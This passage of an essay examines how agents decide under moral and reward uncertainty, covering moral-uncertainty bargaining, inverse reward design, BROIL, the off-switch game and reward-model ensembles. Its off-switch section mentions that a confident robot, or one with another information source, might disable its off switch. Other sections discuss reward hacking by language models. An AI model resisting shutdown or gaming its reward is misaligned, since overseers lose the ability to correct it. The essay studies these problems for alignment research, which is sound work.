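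In Torn Up, neither representative can offer the other anything, so the money divides 60/40. In Procreation, each would do better by funding their own cause whatever the other did, but they both gain from a binding agreement. The product of their gains is

(10(f − c) + 3m)(−10(f − c) + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

which is highest when all the money goes to malaria nets. A theory with a tiny credence and astronomical stakes can't take over, because the product ignores its scale and its representative owns only a tiny share.

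When the options are indivisible, each representative instead holds a lottery ticket that gives it a chance of deciding equal to the donor's credence in its theory. In Mining Safari, an even lottery between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it. But in the case as described, six giraffes and 12 canaries would then survive, which should make the values 18 and 9. The representatives reach the same bargain with either pair of figures, but the option with the higher expected choiceworthiness changes. With 16 and 8, blocking neither shaft averages 12, less than the 12.5 for saving the canaries. With 18 and 9, it averages 13.5 and is the better option.

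### How the market differs from the Nash product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as exponents in the Nash product. Kaczmarek and colleagues use them to divide the money, and then maximise the ordinary product of the gains over what each representative could achieve alone. The two methods can recommend very different donations. Suppose that in Torn Up each theory values its best charity at 5 per dollar and its second-best at 4. With doing nothing as the disagreement point, the weighted Nash product is highest when Jane gives everything to deworming, and so is expected choiceworthiness. In the market she still gives 60/40, because neither representative gains by giving up any of their share.

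The market leads to proportional giving because the moral theories start out owning proportional shares of the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" this response. Someone who doubts that Jane should split her money can therefore doubt that a moral theory owns part of it, just as a bettor can deny that a possible future self owns part of the stake. The account works better as an explanation of when donors who like to split their money should stop.

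The approach is least convincing when no deal is available. Suppose a person can save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man, George, in front of it, and has 10 per cent credence in a theory on which they should push him. If each theory gets lottery tickets in proportion to the person's credence in it, there is a 10 per cent chance that they should kill George. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The three also suggest an alternative, taking whichever action the lottery is most likely to select.

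That spares George, but it ignores the stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat, and who has 60 per cent credence that eating it is fine and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism. Under the alternative rule, this person should eat the meat if they consider the choice by itself. Under expected choiceworthiness, they should not, on any scale that makes cannibalism much worse than a slightly less enjoyable meal.

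The market also has the problem of separate choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues respond that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider all four of her plans, so she should bargain over them together and choose the second. They add, citing unpublished work by Lloyd, that expected choiceworthiness has a similar problem when it relies on normalised values. Their answer works for Jenny, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead someone can plan. Two donors with the same money and credences could have to act differently because one has a better memory. No philosopher seems to have published a reply to the paper yet.

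### From moral theories to reward functions

Jenny's problem applies to any agent that has several reward hypotheses and takes logarithms one decision at a time. A household robot unsure whether its owner cares more about safety or speed could make the same kind of mistake if its designer applied the logarithm separately to cooking and cleaning. But an agent that calculates the expected return of a whole policy under each hypothesis, and only then takes logarithms, bargains over all its decisions at once. This also deals with Gustafsson's case if the policy covers what the agent will do after it learns more. The remaining difficulty is computational, and Jenny's problem returns whenever a designer has to break the decisions into separate parts.

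Doug's difficulty with infinite wrongs is less likely to arise, because a designer can require every reward function to be finite. Moral theories have no such guarantee, and some may rank acts without specifying how much better one is than another. Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any rule for moral uncertainty produces pathological results. This kind of argument depends on which theories one must consider, and a designer can work with a much narrower set of reward functions.

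A moral theory can also permit more than one option. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for a car but could use the money to save a child's life. Under the common-sense theory he mostly believes, either choice is permissible. The market lets him give everything, or only the share that matches his credence in a more demanding theory. Under a reward function, two options are equally good only if their rewards are equal, so an agent has no comparable freedom unless its designer adds it.

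Reward hypotheses may also be easier to compare with one another than moral theories are. Critics of expected choiceworthiness argue that each moral system is a complete way of seeing the world and has no unit in common with the others. Hypotheses about what one owner wants are often much more alike. If they all agree on the value of an hour of the owner's time and differ only over how much a tidy house is worth, the hour can serve as the common unit. Expected reward can then be calculated in that unit, so it is no longer an advantage that the bargaining rule doesn't need one.

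## A robot on terrain its designer did not foresee

Alice, an engineer, is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. In use, the robot comes to a field of lava, which Alice never thought of and gave no penalty. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight in. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should instead infer what Alice probably wanted from the reward function she wrote and the terrain she tested it on.

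### A reward function as evidence

The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward function that led to good behaviour in her training environment. Suppose the reward for a route is w·φ, where φ lists the route's features (such as the number of grass cells it crosses) and w gives the weight of each. If w is what Alice really wants, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

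exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average list of features for a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out its credence in each possible w.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes, and lava's weight has no effect on the formula. Her reward function is therefore evidence about grass and dirt but not about lava. Unless the robot's prior links lava to the other terrains, its credences about lava do not change.

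The robot chooses a route by drawing a sample of reward functions from its updated credences and planning for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected maximising expected reward because it would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". In the version that worked best, the robot takes the worst sampled reward separately for each step, so a single sampled function that penalises lava is enough to keep it away. Like the logarithm, this method depends on each hypothesis's zero point, and measuring rewards from the average features of the training routes worked best.

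The experiments used simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched during training but differed on lava. One gave the same reading for lava as for grass, and the other gave the same reading as for the target. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, with no label for lava. The robot that inferred Alice's intentions ran into lava much less often than one that followed her function literally. Both did worse when her function relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

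The literal robot had neither the updated credences nor the cautious planner, so the experiment did not test either one separately. A robot that had the credences but maximised expected reward would have been a useful comparison. If its prior made lava equally likely to be good or bad, by similar amounts, it would have crossed lava whenever that was shorter. If lava was harmful on average under the prior, it could have gone around without a cautious planner. The researchers acknowledge that the cautious planner would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava.

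### Between the average and the worst case

Planning only for the worst case can produce a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise, known as BROIL, which is the mixture that Javed and colleagues later used. A BROIL agent maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst cases)

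where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and the tail of worst cases covers a share of credence such as 5 per cent. The designer chooses both numbers. Because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, the agent can find the best policy by linear programming, which handles thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one test, an agent maintains a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage it can replace parts or do nothing, and doing nothing is more likely to be very expensive as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and λ at 1, the agent never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. With λ at 0, it always replaces parts at the last stage and sometimes replaces them at the two stages before that.

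Another test resembles the lava problem. A demonstrator walks to an exit over white cells, and the agent has to infer how bad red cells are. With λ at 1, the agent takes a shortcut across red. With λ at 0, its route depends on the baseline it measures its return against. If the baseline is zero, it still crosses one red cell, because white cells may be bad too and the detour crosses more of them. If the baseline is the demonstrator's return, it avoids red altogether.

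Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous movement and unknown dynamics with a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to improve the objective. Their algorithm gives extra weight to the hypotheses under which the current policy does worst. With λ at 0.8 and a tail of 5 per cent, a hypothesis in the tail counts six times as much as it would outside. An agent that maximised Σᵢ pᵢ log Vᵢ would also give extra weight to hypotheses under which it does badly, but more gradually, since each would have weight pᵢ/Vᵢ. It would also need every Vᵢ to be positive, whereas many of the rewards in these tasks are penalties.

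In the paper's navigation task, a robot can cross a grey region or go around it. The effect of crossing is −500 or −40 with probability 0.05 each, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.4. (The printed formula subtracts these values, but in the paper's discussion, positive values are bonuses.) The average is +5, so the robot crosses when λ is high. As λ falls, it takes longer routes that avoid more of the grey region.

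They also had robots learn rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The table compares BROIL with Bayesian REX, which maximises the average of the inferred reward functions.

| Task and measure | Average reward | BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the forbidden border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps in an uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

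In a boxing video game, BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. For the rubbish and boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ they tried, which somewhat overstates BROIL's performance.

The rubbish result is weaker evidence against maximising expected reward than it looks. After three comparisons, the robot's average estimate of the reward was about the same for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish. But all the rubbish lay in the white area, so a robot that perfectly maximised that average would presumably have collected it as well. The robot that collected 1.6 pieces probably had a poor estimate of the reward and also failed to maximise that estimate.

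The robot arm example is closer to Alice's problem. None of the demonstrations entered the uncertain region, so the region's inferred weight could be anything from −1 to +1, and the average happened to be positive. If the average had been slightly below zero, a robot maximising expected reward would have had no reason to enter. BROIL kept the arm from acting on an estimate that had almost no evidence behind it.

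Robots that drive off-road now use similar methods. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes a vehicle that learns a distribution of possible costs for each patch of ground and plans using the average of the worst costs. The vehicle becomes more cautious when moving fast and less cautious when making little progress.

### The shortcut and the detour

A small example helps separate the robot's caution from its beliefs. Suppose a detour is worth 20 under every reward hypothesis. A shortcut over lava is worth 32 if Alice doesn't mind the robot crossing it and 12 if she does. The robot considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

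| Plan | Lava is harmless | Lava is bad | Expected reward | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shortcut | 32 | 12 | 22 | 19.6 |
| Ask Alice, then choose | 31 | 19 | 25 | 24.3 |

If the robot can't ask, it takes the shortcut when maximising expected reward and the detour when maximising the expected logarithm. A robot using BROIL with a tail of half its credence or less takes the detour if λ is below 0.8.

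Let q be the robot's credence that lava is bad. The shortcut's expected reward is 32 − 20q, which falls to the detour's 20 when q is 0.6. Its geometric mean reward falls to 20 when q is about 0.48, so the two criteria disagree only for credences between 0.48 and 0.6. Someone who thinks the robot should obviously take the detour may believe that unfamiliar ground is more likely to be bad than good, and if so, they should give the robot that prior.

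The size of the possible loss matters even more. Real lava would destroy the robot. If crossing it were worth −1,000 in the bad case, a robot maximising expected reward would take the detour whenever q was above about 1.2 per cent. The loss in the example is only 8, which is reasonable to risk for a gain of 12 unless the designer has another reason to dislike the risk.

The experiments with BROIL often use priors that make the dangerous option attractive. In one of Javed and colleagues' tasks, a region of a table has an 80 per cent chance of giving a robot arm a bonus of 2 and only a 10 per cent chance of giving it a penalty of 2. This prior helps show that λ changes the robot's behaviour. But few people would expect unfamiliar ground to be beneficial four times in five, so the prior is a poor test of how a sensible maximiser of expected reward would treat such ground.

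Changing the criterion also does not reliably make up for a bad prior. Adding any constant above 4 to every reward in the example makes the expected logarithm favour the shortcut. The caution of the worst-case planner in *Inverse Reward Design* depends on how many reward functions it samples, and the designer may have chosen that number to save computing time. If q is 0.05, a sample of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one function on which lava is bad, while a sample of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance.

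Caution can still be useful when nobody can supply a good prior. If a robot compares many unfamiliar routes, a penalty for uncertainty gives it some rough protection against the optimizer's curse, though shrinking the estimates addresses the cause.

### Asking first

Now suppose the robot can ask Alice about lava by giving up 1 unit of reward. If she says it is harmless, the robot takes the shortcut and ends up with 31. Otherwise it takes the detour and ends up with 19. This plan is better than either route alone under both criteria. The maximiser of expected reward would give up as much as 4 units to ask, since the answer would raise its expected reward from 22 to 26 before that deduction. The maximiser of the expected logarithm would give up slightly more, about 5.1.

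The advantage of asking is general. Let y be an answer the robot might receive and P(i | y) its credence in hypothesis i after hearing it. If asking is free, then

Σ_y P(y) max_π Σᵢ P(i | y) Vᵢ(π) ≥ max_π Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(π)

A free answer never lowers the robot's expected reward, provided the robot updates correctly and asking doesn't itself change the rewards. After any answer, the robot can still follow the policy that was best without asking, so the best policy given that answer is at least as good by the robot's new credences. Averaged over all the answers, the new credences equal the old ones, so the old policy's average value is the same as before. The robot's expected reward rises if at least one possible answer would make another policy better.

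The same proof works for a robot that maximises the expected logarithm of its reward. A robot that takes the logarithm of expected reward under each hypothesis gets the same guarantee only if it commits in advance to a response to each possible answer. If it reconsiders after an answer that leaves some doubt, it can end up worse off, as in Gustafsson's case of a person about to read a new moral argument.

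How much reward the robot should give up to ask Alice depends on how reliable her answer is. Suppose she answers correctly with probability a. Following her answer then has an expected reward of 16 + 10a, before subtracting any reward lost by asking. If asking reduces the reward by 1, it beats the shortcut's 22 only if a is above 0.7. If a is 0.6 or less, asking is worthless even if it doesn't reduce the reward, because the robot would do at least as well to take the shortcut whatever she said.

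Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a simulated robot that asks questions and acts cautiously. It moves around grids of 12 by 12 cells and repeatedly shows a simulated designer several reward functions. The designer picks the function that leads to the best behaviour on each grid. Asking about several grids let the robot identify the true reward function after 10 to 30 updates of its credences. An earlier method that used only one grid came close after about 50 questions but never identified the function completely. Liampas's robot needed about 40 updates when new kinds of terrain kept appearing.

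Liampas compared a planner that maximised expected reward with several cautious ones. While the robot was still unsure of the reward function, the cautious planners chose routes with less variable rewards but earned much less. Sometimes they stayed near the start instead of going to the goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". These differences disappeared at about the point where the other planner became optimal, because by then the robot had learned the reward function from a simulated designer's answers to its questions. A human designer would probably give less reliable answers than the simulated one, which knew the true reward function.

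### The off-switch game

A robot can also learn about its objective by letting a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise U but doesn't know its value.

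Let h(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

E[h(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the human allows every good action and blocks every bad one, the first term is the average of U with negative values replaced by zero. This can't be less than E[U] or 0, so the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

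The shortcut example fits this game if taking the detour replaces being switched off. The shortcut is worth either 12 or −8 relative to the detour, with an average of 2. If a human blocks the shortcut only when it is bad, the robot averages 6. Waiting for the human therefore adds 4, which is also the most the robot would give up to ask Alice.

This depends on the human's decision being informative. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would average the results of acting and being off, so it could never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. This human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/k)), where k measures how error-prone they are. In the shortcut example, waiting is worthwhile if k is below about 25.6. At that level the human blocks a harmless shortcut 38 per cent of the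 time and allows a bad one 42 per cent of the time, so even a fairly unreliable supervisor is worth consulting.

If the robot's credences about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² E[h′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here h′(U) is how fast the probability of permission rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human tends to allow better actions. The second is the loss from overriding the robot's best guess for no reason. Waiting can be worthwhile only if the human's tendency to allow better actions is positive on average. The researchers' counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

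A robot that is certain of its objective has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference to the robot. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

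The robot that defers in this game maximises plain expected reward. Maximising the expected logarithm of reward could even discourage deference. If being switched off counts as a reward of zero, the robot will treat it as infinitely bad, so the designer would have to move the zero point first. Whichever criterion the robot uses, the guarantee of deference assumes that the human is its only source of information. A robot with another way to learn its objective might disable the switch, find out what the human wants and then decide for itself.

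### Rewards that must all be high

Developers of language models use logarithms to combine rewards. They usually start with a reward model, a network that scores responses and is trained on people's choices between pairs of them. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is s(r_A − r_B), where r is a response's score and s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

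Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that the raw score is the wrong thing to maximise. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and want the trained model to produce each response in proportion to its original probability multiplied by its chance of being good. The penalised training produces responses in proportion to their original probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward (when the penalty has a weight of 1). The reward should therefore be the logarithm of the chance of being good:

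log s(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference response's score. This is nearly a straight line for poor responses and levels off for very good ones. For example, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes a response ten times more likely under the raw score but only 1.01 times more likely under the new one.

If a response must be both helpful and harmless, and people's judgements of the two are independent, its chance of being both is the product of the separate chances. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so developers can add the transformed rewards. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, and another has a 45 per cent chance of meeting one and a 99 per cent chance of meeting the other. Adding the raw rewards gives the two responses equal totals, but adding the transformed rewards makes the balanced response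 about 1.8 times as likely.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models trained on about 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 21,000 for harmlessness. For each property alone, the transformed reward beat the raw one however far the model had moved from its original behaviour. The model also relied less on tricks that raise the score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional. When the researchers combined the two rewards, the transformed version did better on both properties at once. The gain depended on the reference value. When they used zero as the reference for every prompt, taking the log-sigmoid of the raw score gave worse results than leaving the score alone.

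This method adds logarithms across several rewards, as a Kelly-style rule does across reward hypotheses, but it solves a different problem, because helpfulness and harmlessness both certainly matter, whereas only one of several rival hypotheses is true. With rival hypotheses, the chance that a response is good is the average of its chances under each, weighted by credence. Suppose one response has a 60 per cent chance of being good under either of two hypotheses, and another has chances of 99 and 30 per cent. If both standards apply, the first response is better, by 36 per cent to about 30. If only one applies and each is equally likely, the second is better, by 64.5 per cent to 60. In Wang and colleagues' derivation, the logarithm would then go outside the average, where it doesn't change the ranking.

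Later experiments on combining requirements have had mixed results. To train a model that reads images and text, *SAIL-RL* (2025) used separate rewards for deciding whether to think, thinking well and answering correctly. Multiplying the three rewards gave scores of 49.4, 63.8 and 66.1 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.1, 60.7 and 63.8 for averaging them. *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trains an assistant to control a smart home, reports that accuracy fell by 4.62 per cent when a sum replaced a product that gave no reward if any requirement failed. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), however, sums and products led to similar final performance on mathematics problems, although the model learned slightly faster at first with the product.

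*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) tests the log-sigmoid method in a harder setting. The researchers rewarded language models for answers that were both correct and brief, and measured accuracy on 1,498 new problems after 500 training steps. Models trained on the plain sum of the two rewards learned the easier one, brevity, almost perfectly but gave few correct answers. The log-sigmoid method did not prevent this, and neither did taking the lower of the two rewards. All three methods kept only about 38 to 44 per cent of the baseline accuracy, while the paper's own method kept about 90 per cent.

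### Reward models that disagree

Research on ensembles comes closer to rival hypotheses. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response, and developers treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They may train on the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate or are limiting cases of one formula:

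−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, E averages over the ensemble, and β sets the degree of caution. The formula gives close to the average reward when β is very large and close to the lowest reward when β is very small. If r is normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β).

If the shortcut is worth either 32 or 12, its score under the formula is below the detour's 20 when β is less than about 24.3. Under the variance penalty, the threshold is close to that, at 25. But when β is 2, the shortcut scores 13.4 under the formula and −3 under the variance penalty, even though it is worth at least 12 under every hypothesis.

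This measure takes the logarithm after averaging, so the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, and the caution comes from the exponential inside the average. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but doubling every reward makes it more cautious. If the agent maximized the expected logarithm of reward instead, doubling every reward would leave its choices unchanged, while adding a constant could change them. Javed and colleagues tried an exponential measure of this kind in place of the average over the worst cases and got similar results.

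Hahami and colleagues derive the caution by imagining an adversary who can shift the agent's credences towards low rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so. When they instead average over the uncertainty in a standard probabilistic model of choice, both signs in the formula flip, and uncertainty makes an option look better than its mean. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Their theoretical paper includes no training experiments, but it cites earlier evidence that using the lowest score from an ensemble can do worse than averaging the scores if the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes.

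Shared mistakes are a problem for every way of combining the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate that ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent judges. They prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error common to all of them, because the same scores could come from accurate judges rating a response of different quality. Searching through more candidate responses makes it easier to find one that scores well because of the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the result closer to that of their common mean, which may be biased.

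If every reward model was trained on data without lava and happened to score lava highly, then the average, the minimum and the geometric mean would all send the robot across it. Alice's robot avoids lava because its method keeps hypotheses on which lava is bad, even though nothing in training supports them. No criterion can help unless the robot forms its credences in a way that keeps such hypotheses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses this part of the problem. When the researchers used each of three reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses, the standard model gave its picks the highest scores, but a separate model standing in for human judgement rated those picks lowest and the Bayesian model's picks highest.

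None of these experiments compares maximizing an expected logarithm across rival reward hypotheses with maximizing expected reward. Some recent algorithms use a geometric mean in their objective, but they apply it to a single known reward. Sheng and Baumann use it for growth over time. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to stop a few unusual words in a response from dominating a training step.

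In a direct comparison, if the researchers drew the true reward function from the agent's own credences, a perfect maximiser of expected reward would by definition earn the highest average reward, and a perfect maximiser of expected log reward would earn the highest geometric mean. The logarithmic agent could earn a higher average reward only if the credences were wrong or training fell short of the best policy. A fair test would therefore give both agents the same few demonstrations and include a third agent that maximises expected reward using a better prior. If the third agent did as well as the logarithmic one, the designer would do better to improve the prior than to use the logarithm.
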